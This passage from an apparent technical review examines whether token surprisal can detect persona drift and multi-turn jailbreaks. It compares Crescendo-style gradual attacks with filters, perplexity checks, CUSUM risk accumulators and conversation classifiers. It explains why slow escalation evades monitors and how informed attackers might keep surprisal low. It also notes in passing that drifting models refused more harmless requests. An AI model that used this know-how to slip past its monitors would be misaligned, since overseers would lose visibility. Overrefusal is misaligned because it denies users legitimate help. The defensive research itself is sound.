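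Other researchers ask the model the same questions at different points in a conversation. In *SPASM* (2026), a simulated character answers questions about its concerns, emotions and motivation before the conversation starts and again as it proceeds. The method measures how far the embedding of each later answer is from that of the original answer, and adds up these distances as an area under a curve. Like a running total of surprisal, this area keeps growing even after drift has levelled off.

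In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the question method to 57 long sessions of real work with coding agents. At chosen points they copied the context and used the copy to ask the model questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. They discarded each copy afterwards, so the questions could not affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler of the same length minus the average score after the real session.

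In one session of 1,242 user turns, the gap was at least 0.30 in absolute value for 17 of 23 models. Among models tested at all 12 points, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. In later tests in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6.

These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that coding keeps models in the Assistant persona, because the two studies measured different things. Lu and colleagues tracked activations while the model was helping with code. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards, and counted a plain answer such as "Python" as less assistant-like than a statement that the model has no preferences. All 23 models also read a session that a Claude model had produced, so the study did not measure how their own replies changed over time.

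The measured size of the drift depends heavily on the judge. Over all 57 sessions, the main judge gave an average gap of 0.165 for one Claude model, but the averages from five families of judge differed in sign. The judges still agreed on which models drifted more. Ding and colleagues also report that changing a model's activations along one axis did not reproduce the behavioural score, so two measures of "persona drift" may not track the same change.

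The timing of drift was more consistent. Drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced points in each session and declined slightly afterwards. If ordinary chats behave the same way, a baseline taken from the opening turns could contain most of the drift the monitor is meant to detect.

The largest effects come from models that adapt to their users. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* describes 2,940 simulated conversations between Gemma 2 27B and users with contrasting styles, such as ironic and diplomatic. The model's activations shifted to match the user, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations) of 3.4 to 6.4, which means the two groups hardly overlap. With neutral users, topic category alone explained 53 to 64 per cent of the variation in the model's measured personality.

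### Whether surprisal tracks these measures

No study seems to have tested a surprisal signal against any of these measures of drift over a conversation. Searches of the preprint literature found none, but they could have missed work published elsewhere.

The nearest evidence is indirect. G. reported a correlation between the log-likelihood ratio and the distance between activations, but for personas set by fixed instructions, many of them theatrical. In the τ-bench conversations, reminders improved both the divergence and the judge's ratings. The reminders could have done this by making the next reply more predictable to both models, with no lasting effect on the test model's behaviour.

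A direct test would not be hard. The three models Lu and colleagues studied have public weights, so anyone with enough computing power could calculate both the gap E and the position on the Assistant Axis for the same replies. Ding and colleagues have released their sessions, and a rerun with the open model Qwen3-32B found drift in all 57. Researchers could score that model's answers the same way.

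The gap tends to rise as a conversation builds on itself, and drift may rise too. Two quantities that both rise with turn number will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated, so a fair test would compare conversations at the same turn, or check whether an unusually large rise in the gap comes with an unusually large move along the axis. The test should also include long conversations about one subject in which the persona stays stable, and short ones in which the persona changes but the subject does not. If the gap rose equally in both, it would be measuring context rather than persona.

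### Drift that does no harm

Even a perfect measure of drift would not measure danger, because drift can make a model safer. In the 100-round conversations, models refused more unsafe requests as their personas faded. A model playing Lestat at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully, but refused after 102 rounds. The same drift would be a failure for a service that sells conversations with characters. When users kept interviewing the character, the models also began to refuse more harmless requests.

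Users may want a model to adapt to them. Someone who writes in short, ironic sentences may prefer replies in the same style, and a model that becomes gentle when a user mentions a death in the family is behaving well. Both adaptations would widen the gap between the live conversation and the reference, but so would encouraging a user's delusions by agreeing with them a little more each time. Someone measuring only the gap could not tell these cases apart.

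Requested role-play is easier to handle in principle. If the user asks the model to play a pirate in the first message, the turn score will flag every later pirate reply, because the reference no longer contains the request. The operator could add the request to the reference, so that only departures from the agreed role raise the score. But then the monitor would miss any harmful persona the user asks for, and the operator would need a separate check for which roles are acceptable.

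An operator also cannot tell from an alarm what to correct, and knowing that may matter more than when the alarm comes. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) ran 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD, and compared several ways of keeping the models in character.

| Correction | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| Short reminder to stay in character | 22–27% |
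| Full description of the persona, repeated | 35–38% |
| New instruction about the specific behaviours that had changed | 87% |

The researchers gave the first two corrections either on a fixed schedule or only when a monitor detected drift, and found no evidence that waiting for the monitor worked better. The 87 per cent may be too favourable, because the specific instructions targeted the same questionnaire ratings that were then used to measure drift. Writing those instructions also required knowing which behaviours had become too strong or too weak. A surprisal score is one number per reply, so an operator would need another tool to identify what had changed.

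## Whether surprisal catches multi-turn manipulation that filters miss

The most ambitious claim for surprisal trajectories is that they can reveal an attack spread across a conversation even when a content filter passes every message. This might work because a manipulated model writes differently, even if each sentence looks harmless. But an attacker who shifts the conversation in small steps keeps it coherent, and coherent text has low surprisal, so the trajectory may not reveal the attack.

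### Harm that no single message contains

Li and colleagues classify multi-turn jailbreaks by how the attacker pursues the harmful goal. An attacker can escalate gradually within one conversation, repeat the same request with a new approach after each refusal, try several versions of a conversation in parallel, or split the task across separate sessions. Many attacks combine these patterns.

They also tested whether this organisation matters or whether any long conversation weakens a model's safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the attacker asked directly, repeated the request in different words, or led up to it gradually from harmless subjects. The repeated and gradual conversations were of similar length.

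| Model | Direct request | Repeated request | Gradual approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repetition barely helped. In a related test, shuffling the lead-up so that it no longer became steadily more sensitive cut success from 96 to 24 per cent on Vicuna-7B and from 82 to 48 per cent on Llama 3, though success stayed at 100 per cent on Mistral.

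A filter that judges each message alone ignores order, so it would give the ordered and shuffled versions about the same scores. Surprisal depends on order when the monitor scores each message in context. But the shuffled version jumps from point to point and would probably have the higher surprisal, so the ordered version, which is the more effective attack, would look more ordinary.

Reading the whole conversation is not enough to catch multi-turn manipulation. *ObjexMT* (2025) tested whether six language models could work out an attacker's hidden objective from a dialogue. Their accuracy was 15 to 20 percentage points lower on dialogues of five or six turns than on those of one or two, but their confidence stayed high. Accuracy recovered at seven turns or more because attackers often restated the goal.

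### The case for a statistical trace

If manipulation has changed the model's persona, excess surprisal across many small word choices may reveal it, even when a content filter finds nothing harmful. Amram's experiment with secretly hostile assistants supports this, since surprisal detected hidden instructions in answers that looked like ordinary advice.

Surprisal may also reveal a jailbreak more directly. If the attacker's last message makes a request that the model would normally refuse, a compliant reply has high surprisal when scored with only the original instructions and that message as context.

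The success rates on Llama 3.3 70B give an idea of the size of this effect. If a particular request had a 5 per cent chance of success when asked directly and a 44 per cent chance after a gradual approach, the model's decision to comply would by itself add

ln(0.44 / 0.05) = 2.2 nats

to the reply's excess surprisal. For a request that succeeds directly only once in 10,000 attempts, the figure would be 8.4 nats. Most of it would fall on the first few tokens, where a reply turns into either a refusal or an answer. Averaged over a reply of 300 tokens, 2.2 nats is only 0.007 nats per token, so a monitor would have to examine the opening separately.

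Wu, Zhang and Gao found in *Furina* (2026) that several kinds of successful jailbreaks tend to raise the average entropy of the model's output tokens.

### The case against

The direct trace depends on the last message containing the harmful request, which is often missing in gradual attacks. In Crescendo, a well-known attack, each message builds on the model's previous reply and goes slightly further (*PsychoPass*, 2026). Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, examined successful Crescendo conversations and found that the attackers rarely stated the final request outright. Without the earlier conversation, the reference may therefore have nothing to refuse. The reply would still have high excess surprisal, but so would any harmless reply that relies on earlier turns.

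The user's messages are even weaker evidence, because an attack made in small steps spreads its improbability over many tokens. Suppose one in 10,000 harmless conversations would reach the attack's final subject in the same number of turns. Reaching that subject accounts for only ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, of the conversation's total surprisal. Over ten messages of 40 tokens each, this is 0.023 nats per token. If the surprisal of a single token has a standard deviation of 2 nats and tokens are independent, the total over 400 tokens has a standard deviation of 40 nats, more than four times the 9.2 nats to be detected.

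The model's replies provide evidence too slowly to detect a short attack. The successful Crescendo attacks that Sheta and colleagues collected averaged 3.1 user messages. In Amram's test, one answer provided little evidence, and strong separation took 30 answers. At that rate, three answers would give an AUROC of only about 0.70.

Evidence from the model's internal states also suggests that surprisal may miss multi-turn manipulation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) used a classifier to label the internal state at each token as harmful or benign. As Crescendo conversations grew longer, the share labelled harmful tended to fall, partly because of the model's own replies. Those states produce the next-token probabilities, so surprisal may also make the live conversation look increasingly ordinary.

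Lu and colleagues found that emotional and philosophical conversations can cause persona drift without an attack, so a surprisal alarm would not prove manipulation. A detector of persona change could flag a grieving user's conversation. It could also miss an attacker who gets the model to give harmful information in the Assistant's usual tone.

### Direct tests

No published study seems to have compared a surprisal trajectory with a content filter on multi-turn attacks. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) summarises defences that use conversation history. Some reason over the dialogue, some carry a graph or a recurrent state from turn to turn, and others accumulate evidence of risk. The summary mentions none that use token probabilities.

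The closest test used static perplexity. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested 13 safeguards against nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B. Two of the attacks, ActorAttack (600 queries) and X-Teaming (100 harmful requests), were multi-turn, and X-Teaming adapted to the defended model. The perplexity filter scored text with Llama 2 7B and, like Jain and colleagues' filter, took its threshold from a collection of plain harmful requests.

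| Safeguard applied to user messages | ActorAttack flagged | X-Teaming flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard | 3.3% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 24.3% | 2% |
| Gradient Cuff | 35.2% | 29% |

WildGuard is another trained content filter, and Gradient Cuff detects attacks from how small changes affect the model's tendency to refuse. Perplexity caught nothing in either set, so it caught nothing that Llama Guard missed. It detected only the GCG attack, and flagged only 38 per cent of those prompts.

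The filter had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 safeguards on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but a filter that flags so few prompts will rarely flag harmless ones. A stricter threshold might have caught some attacks. The filter also did not compare messages with one another or score the model's replies, so the test provides little evidence about how surprisal changes over a conversation. It does show that the simplest surprisal signal cannot make up for what Llama Guard misses.

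Detectors that read the model's replies as well as the user's messages helped against ActorAttack but not against X-Teaming. ActorAttack succeeded in 22.7 per cent of cases with no safeguard and in 10.7 per cent with GuardReasoner, the best of these detectors. X-Teaming succeeded in 91 per cent of cases with no safeguard and in 95 to 96 per cent with each of the three detectors. The slight rise probably reflects variation between runs, since X-Teaming writes new messages each time.

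The entropy tests by Alshaalan and Rodrigues, Nikolenko et al., and Dang et al. cover only single prompts, as does the perplexity test by Pratap et al.

### Adding up risk from turn to turn

Several detectors accumulate evidence over a conversation but measure harmfulness instead of surprisal. *SafeDream* (2026) applies CUSUM to the estimated risk r of each turn. It converts the risk to log-odds, subtracts their average κ in harmless conversations, and adds the result to a running total:

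G(t) = max(0, G(t−1) + ln[r / (1 − r)] − κ)

Suppose the typical risk of a harmless turn is 5 per cent, so that κ is −2.94, and the alarm threshold is 5.

| Turn | Estimated risk | Log-odds minus κ | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.56 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 25% | 1.85 | 4.15 |
| 4 | 30% | 2.10 | 6.25 |

The alarm comes at turn 4, although a filter that flags messages with a risk above 50 per cent would have passed all four. CUSUM can therefore detect a slow escalation without token probabilities, as long as the risk scores rise at least slightly. When the total is just below the threshold, SafeDream runs a further check.

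An average over turns would lose this advantage. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that a conversation with 20 equally suspicious turns has the same average as one suspicious turn on its own. Averaging perplexity over a conversation has the same problem. Corll's formula, which needs no language model, instead combines the highest risk of any turn, the share of turns that look suspicious, and the variety of suspicious patterns.

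The formula caught 90.8 per cent of 588 attacks and flagged 1.2 per cent of 10,066 harmless conversations from WildChat. However, the attacks came from WildJailbreak, a collection of individual adversarial prompts, so they may contain more obvious warning signs than an attack that escalates slowly over a conversation.

### Classifiers that read the conversation

Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, trained a two-level classifier. A small language model converts each turn into a summary vector. A second network then reads the sequence of summaries, each labeled with its speaker and position, and can look back at individual words. This takes far less computation than comparing every word in the conversation with every other word.

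They trained it on 98,626 conversations and tested it on 14,038 others, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Two-level classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Same turn encoder, with turns averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |

The second row shows how much the classifier gained from treating the conversation as a sequence. The classifier's F1 was 0.94, compared with a reported 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. But the precision and recall reported for Claude imply an F1 of 0.84, which would increase the difference from 0.07 to 0.10.

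Part of this lead may come from training on the kinds of attack that appear in the test. Hu, Salih and colleagues removed duplicates, but many attack strategies occur in both the training and test sets. The classifier also received whole conversations except for the final reply, so the results do not show how early it could have flagged an attack. It reads at most 256 tokens of each turn and only the latest 24 turns, so an attacker could exploit these limits by putting the important text elsewhere.

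*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (Qiu and Li, 2026) uses a simpler decision rule. Its method, JDPI, trains a text encoder to place harmful texts near one another and away from harmless ones. JDPI then groups the texts in each class into clusters and classifies a new text by its distance from the nearest harmful and harmless cluster centres.

When JDPI scored each user message alone, it flagged 51 per cent of harmless conversations and missed 6 per cent of attacks. When it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, these figures fell to 22 and 4 per cent. Adding the earlier messages may have helped partly because it made the input more like the complete prompts on which Qiu and Li set the threshold. The attacks also used word-substitution ciphers with instructions spread over several turns, so the earlier messages mattered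 more than usual. A comparison classifier with the same encoder flagged every conversation, harmful or not.

Conf-Guard, by Zhang and colleagues, can be added to existing classifiers. It updates a safety score after each reply is generated but before the user sees it, and ends the conversation if the score falls below a threshold. The best versions combine a classifier's judgement with an outlier measure, which is the average distance between the current turn's embedding and its five nearest neighbours among known harmless turns.

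Conf-Guard sets the threshold using attack conversations in which someone has marked the first harmful reply. If the target is to stop 95 per cent of attacks and there are 60 calibration conversations, the threshold must stop at least 58 of the 60 before the marked reply. It then has at least a 95 per cent chance of stopping a new attack before a harmful reply reaches the user.

This guarantee requires the new attack to be exchangeable with the calibration attacks, but it still holds if the attacker adapts from turn to turn within a conversation. When Zhang and colleagues tested strategies missing from the calibration set, the guaranteed rate held in most cases but not all. A system that ended every conversation immediately would also satisfy the guarantee.

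The table shows how often the attacker still received at least one harmful reply at a threshold that halted 5 per cent of harmless conversations.

| Conversations | Conf-Guard | Best single classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, WildChat | 19.8% | 31.4% |
| Same, with a more compliant model | 47.2% | 56.2% |
| Automated attacks on GPT-5 | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Automated attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.1% | 9.6% |

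Like surprisal, the outlier measure detects unusual text, and adding it generally reduced false alarms at a given level of protection. But it measures unusual meaning, so a fluent reply on a rare subject can be far from every known harmless turn without containing an improbable sentence. A surprisal score could replace this measure in Conf-Guard, but nobody seems to have tried it.

### Gradients across turns

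Sheta and colleagues tested GradSafe, a detector whose signal is mathematically close to surprisal. GradSafe adds the start of a compliant answer, such as "Sure", to the user's text and computes the model's loss on those added tokens, which is their surprisal. It then calculates the gradient, which measures how that surprisal would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how similar its gradient is to the average for known harmful prompts.

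One extension of GradSafe to conversations slides a window over the user's messages and takes the highest score. With Llama 3.1 8B and windows of three messages, it separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 synthetic harmless conversations with an AUROC of 0.98. Against 2,000 harmless conversations from WildChat, the AUROC fell to 0.76. The threshold that had flagged 9 per cent of the synthetic conversations flagged 91 per cent of the real ones.

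The next table gives the AUROC against WildChat for different amounts of context.

| Attacks and model | One message | Three messages | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Human-written, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Successful Crescendo, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

More context made the detector worse on Llama, perhaps because harmless messages diluted the signal from the few suspicious ones. JDPI improved with more context, but its attacks spread their instructions over several messages. Whether more context helps therefore depends on both the attack and how the detector combines messages.

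The Crescendo results are the most worrying for a surprisal monitor, because those attacks looked more harmless than ordinary traffic. Sheta and colleagues attribute this partly to the attacks' neutral, formal wording. Conversation length may also have contributed, since 63 per cent of the WildChat conversations had more than three user messages and so had more chances of a high maximum score. But scoring all messages at once, which does not use a maximum, worked just as poorly.

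Given only the same user messages, Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of about 0.45 on the human-written attacks and between 0.14 and 0.19 on successful Crescendo attacks. These scores do not measure how well it works when it can also read the replies, where the harmful content usually appears.

### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What it measures | Earliest possible alarm | What confuses it |
|---|---|---|---|
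| Surprisal of user messages | How well each message fits the text before it | Before the reply | Gradual escalation; harmless code and changes of topic |
| Excess surprisal of replies | How far the conversation has changed the reply | Once enough of the reply exists | References to earlier turns; harmless role-play and drift |
| Content filter on single messages | Harmful meaning in one message | Before the reply | Aims spread over several turns; harmless talk about sensitive subjects |
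| Accumulated risk | Repeated or rising signs of harm | After several turns | Attacks with low risk scores; long discussions of sensitive subjects |
| Conversation classifier | Meaning and order of the turns | At any turn, in principle | Unfamiliar attacks; text beyond its length limits |
| Gradient score | Similarity to known harmful requests | Before the reply | Neutral wording; a different model or source of traffic |

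Excess surprisal is the only signal in the table that measures a change in the model's behaviour without needing a definition of harm. It could therefore detect kinds of manipulation that are missing from a classifier's training data. It would also detect harmless changes, so its value depends on how often it catches attacks that the other methods miss.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would run a surprisal monitor and the filters on the same conversations. The attacks should include human-written and automated ones that succeeded against the model under test, and should cover several of the patterns Li and colleagues describe. The harmless conversations should come from real traffic, with extra examples of emotional support, role-play and innocent questions about dangerous subjects. Each attack should have a harmless counterpart of similar length and topic, because a running total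 can grow just because a conversation has more turns.

The model under test also has to write all the replies. The human-written attacks that Zhang and colleagues used contain only the user's messages, and the replies in WildChat came from other chatbots. If researchers generated new replies for the attacks but kept the old ones for WildChat, surprisal could separate the two groups by which model wrote the replies. They should also keep attempts the attacker abandoned. *PsychoPass* notes that its Crescendo records omit these, although a live monitor would have had the chance to flag them.

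Four monitors would cover the main possibilities: a content filter on each message and reply, a classifier for whole conversations, CUSUM on a risk score, and CUSUM on excess surprisal. A fifth that uses only the number of turns would show how much of the others' performance is explained by conversation length. Researchers would set each monitor's threshold on harmless conversations kept separate from the test set, so that 1 per cent of conversations, not messages, raise an alarm. With 2,000 harmless test conversations, the measured false-alarm rate would have a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. An alarm should count as a detection only if it comes before the first harmful reply reaches the user.

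The main result would be the number of attacks caught by surprisal alone. Here is an invented outcome for 500 attacks:

| | Surprisal alarm | No surprisal alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alarm | 40 | 310 |
| No filter alarm | 20 | 130 |

Surprisal caught 20 of the 150 attacks that the filter missed. A monitor that raised alarms at random in 1 per cent of conversations would have caught one or two of them, so chance alone would be unlikely to explain the result.

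That would not be enough to justify adding the surprisal monitor. Running both monitors could flag up to 2 per cent of harmless conversations, so the pair should be compared with the filter alone, set to flag the same share of harmless conversations as the pair does. If that share were 2 per cent and the filter alone caught 365 attacks, the pair's total of 370 would be an improvement of only five. Researchers should also compare the pair with the conversation classifier in this way, since it is a stronger alternative than a filter on single messages.

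Researchers should then repeat the test with attackers who know about the surprisal monitor, since informed attackers have already beaten perplexity filters on single prompts. An attacker could try to keep excess surprisal low by restating the context in each message, so that the reference contains it too. But this might reveal the request to the content filter, so the surprisal monitor could help even if it catches few attacks itself. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to count how many of the adapted attacks still succeed against both monitors.

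## Running a surprisal monitor in a live service

A surprisal monitor needs token probabilities, which the model computes for every token it reads or writes. A company that runs its own model has access to them, but a business that builds on another company's closed model often gets only text.

### Who can see the probabilities

Closed models now give less access to log-probabilities. Google added them to Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Later, the developer J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the omission was intentional.

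According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra does not support log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must omit the log-probability setting from any request that has reasoning switched on, and only some models in the family allow reasoning to be switched off. The setting covers the text the model writes, not the text it reads. Claude's interface for software written for OpenAI's models ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*.

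| Model and interface | Probabilities of output tokens | Probabilities of input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only without reasoning | No |
| Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No | No |
| Gemini 3 models | No | No |
| Open model on the operator's own vLLM server | Yes | Yes |

Access to log-probabilities may differ for the newer GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4. Some hosted models do offer them. For example, Spring, a Java framework, includes log-probabilities among its options for DeepSeek's chat API.

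CPD Online needs the entropy at each position, which depends on the whole distribution, but even a working interface returns only the chosen token and a few alternatives. If the five most probable tokens have 90 per cent of the probability, the other 10 per cent adds 0.23 nats to the entropy if it all belongs to one token, but 1.38 nats if spread evenly over 100,000 tokens. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one developer reported that several GPT-5 models returned a server error on requests for two or more alternatives.

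The only probabilities customers can still get are those of the reply in the live conversation, which are the least useful for detecting persona drift.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues suggest that a monitor might estimate uncertainty by sampling repeatedly when an interface returns only text, but they call this an open challenge. Taking 20 samples at each position of a 200-token message would require 4,000 requests. A chat interface also normally answers an unfinished message instead of continuing it.

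A customer can score users' messages with a small open model, as the early perplexity filters did with GPT-2. They can also use an open base model to score replies under two descriptions of the assistant, as in Amram's experiment. But they can't compute excess surprisal against the real conversation, and may not know exactly what input the model received. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* describes a compaction feature that replaces earlier turns with a compressed, encrypted version.

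### What monitoring costs

The entropy test adds only a little arithmetic per token to work the model already does, but the serving software can require much more computation. vLLM, an open program for serving models, can return the log-probability of every input token, as *What is the purpose of prompt logprobs?* explains. It normally caches its work on the earlier part of a conversation so that it doesn't have to process the same text again at the next turn. But according to *Differences from V0*, a guide to vLLM's current version, a request for input log-probabilities makes vLLM bypass this cache and process the whole prompt again.

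In a conversation of 40 turns that each add 500 tokens, a server with the cache processes about 20,000 tokens. Without it, the server processes 500 tokens on the first turn, 1,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 410,000. An operator could avoid the extra work by modifying the software to score each token when it first arrives and store the result.

A monitor also has to treat the sampling temperature consistently. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours probable tokens, and vLLM by default reports probabilities from before this adjustment. For example, three possible tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an average surprisal (entropy) of 1.04 nats. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares these probabilities and rescales them to 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Tokens sampled from the adjusted distribution have an average surprisal of only 0.92 nats under the original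 one. An operator who lowered the temperature after calibrating the monitor would therefore see surprisal fall even if the persona had not changed.

Scoring a reply against a fixed reference requires a second pass over the reply, because the reference has a different context. A common estimate is that a pass takes two operations per model parameter per token. If the instructions, message and reply total 1,500 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations to score them, which takes about half a second on a graphics processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The smallest GPT-2 would take about a thousandth of a second.

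If the aim is to track slow drift, the second pass can run after the user receives the reply. To stop a jailbreak, the service would have to hold back at least the opening of the reply until the monitor has scored it.

### Choosing the scoring model

Scoring with the protected model saves a forward pass, but the operator has to set the thresholds again whenever the model or its system prompt changes, because normal entropy depends on both. A separate scorer gives a message the same score after the protected model is updated, and it works when that model is closed.

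Mura and colleagues compared the two arrangements for prompt filtering and chose a separate scorer. They used the filter mainly to test a new attack, so operators should repeat the comparison on their own traffic.

The protected model is probably better for detecting persona drift. In Amram's experiment, the chat model with its real instructions in context needed far fewer answers to do this than a base model did.

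### A gate in front of a content filter

A fast detector can decide which messages a slower one examines. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD Online as a gate for Llama Guard, which took about half a second per prompt on an H100 graphics processor. The system treated prompts with CPD scores below a threshold as harmless and used Llama Guard to classify only the rest.

The test used the stream that imitates live traffic, in which 724 of the 17,297 prompts were attacks. At the gate thresholds with the highest F1, calls to the first version of Llama Guard fell by 22.3 per cent and calls to the second fell by 16.7 per cent. The next table uses thresholds that skip more calls while keeping F1 the same to two decimal places.

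| Filter | Gate | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | None | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 1 | CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 42.2% |
| Llama Guard 1 | Five-token window | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 18.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | None | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | CPD Online | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 33.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Ten-token window | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 13.5% |

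With Llama Guard 1, the CPD gate skipped 7,301 calls, which would save about 67 minutes of processing at 0.55 seconds per call. The whole-prompt perplexity gate skipped only eight calls with Llama Guard 1 and 27 with Llama Guard 2. The harmless prompts came from a sample with about three times the attacks' perplexity, which put both kinds of perplexity gate at a disadvantage. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also picked the thresholds after seeing the results on this stream, so savings on new traffic could be smaller.

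Adding the CPD gate to Llama Guard 1 raised F1 slightly, but the precision and recall figures imply that it removed about 45 false alarms and let through about 22 more attacks. Some operators would not accept that trade-off.

To keep the loss this small, the gate also had to send nearly 10,000 prompts to Llama Guard, including about 56 per cent of the harmless ones. That many false positives would make it useless as a blocking rule, but in a gate each one adds only half a second of processing, so a weak signal can still be worth using.

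Attacks missing from the test pose a larger risk. An attack that the gate scores as ordinary never reaches the filter, however obvious its meaning. Harmful requests without a suffix, which are the filter's main job to catch, have ordinary entropies, so the gate might forward only 56 per cent of them too. A filter that catches 85 per cent of these requests alone would then catch only about 48 per cent behind the gate, assuming that the two scores are independent.

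An operator could measure this loss by sending a random sample of the skipped messages to the filter. It would be safer to run the filter on every message and use surprisal only to select some for closer examination, but then the gate would save no filter calls.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is the clearest documented example of perplexity checks in software meant for live services. Its default thresholds and error rates are public, but the error rates come from test collections. No provider seems to have published error rates for a perplexity check on its live traffic.

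### Substitutes that need only text

Customers of closed models can monitor the meaning of text instead of token probabilities. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a plug-in for coding agents that converts each user message into an embedding and compares it with short example sentences. Positive examples describe good working habits, such as checking a live website after an update, and negative examples describe known mistakes, such as writing a secret key into a file.

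The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. The drift score is

drift = average similarity to the three closest positive examples − average similarity to the three closest negative examples

If those averages are 0.49 and 0.53, the score is −0.04, which is below the threshold of −0.032, so the system adds a warning to the model's context. A similarity of at least 0.538 to any single negative example also triggers a warning.

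Wang tested successive versions on 100 invented prompts, half of them examples of bad practice.

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Examples written as general maxims | 0.51 |
| Examples rewritten as concrete first-person actions | 0.79 |
| Also a multilingual embedding model | 0.84 |
| Also ten negative examples based on earlier errors | 0.92 |

Wang acknowledges that the last figure is too favourable, because the ten new examples came from test prompts that the system had misclassified. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.83 on separate prompts from real coding sessions, but Wang writes in the section on that test that the results are still to come, so the evidence for real sessions is incomplete.

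Scoring a message takes about 0.16 seconds on an ordinary processor, but the system is closer to a filter for risky requests than to a monitor of persona drift. It scores the user's messages, not the model's replies, so it cannot detect changes in the model's tone or values.

*Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score, which measures how far a dialogue has moved from what the user wanted. It combines signals of meaning, structure and timing into a score that never falls as the dialogue continues. The score's correlation with human ratings is above 0.82, and the computation it requires grows only linearly with the dialogue's length. Because the score cannot fall, it would stay high even after the conversation returned to its purpose. Intent drift also differs from persona drift, since a model can do exactly what a user wants while adopting a dangerous persona.

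An ordinary content filter may be easier for customers to get than any of these. Since June 2026, OpenAI has let developers request a reply together with moderation scores for both the input and the reply.

### What to do after an alarm

When surprisal triggers an alarm, the service can send the whole conversation to a stronger classifier, which checks whether the improbable text or changed style is harmful. Alshaalan and Rodrigues recommend using their detector as a first-stage signal alongside a filter that evaluates meaning, not as the only basis for a decision.

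If the alarm suggests persona drift, the service can restate its original instructions. This is easy to do, but it removed only about a third of the drift in the role-play study by Leins and colleagues. The reminder's position also depends on the interface. Anthropic warns that its OpenAI-compatible layer moves all system messages to the start of the conversation, so a reminder sent at turn 30 would end up before turn 1. Developers who want it to stay in place have to use Anthropic's own interface.

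Telling the model about the alarm may not help much. Wang gave six models 20 risky prompts each, with and without the warning, and had another model score the replies from 0 to 1. With the warning, the average rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a difference that chance could easily produce. Resistance to inventing past agreements improved from 0.800 to 0.871, which was statistically significant, but this was one of four measures. If the four were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about one time in nine.

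Refusal of destructive actions fell slightly, from 0.848 to 0.822, though this could be chance. Wang suggests that the warning may have made the destructive action more prominent by naming it. An operator might therefore do better to restate the desired behaviour without quoting the suspected mistake.

Human reviewers can judge context that a classifier misses, but only for a small number of alarms. A service with a million harmless messages a day and a false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent would produce 5,000 false alarms a day. At two minutes each, reviewing them would take 167 hours, or about 21 people working eight-hour days. Reviewers should therefore see only conversations that a second check also finds suspicious. OpenAI uses similarly graded responses when monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour. The monitor runs while the agent works and can raise an alert or stop the conversation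 for review.

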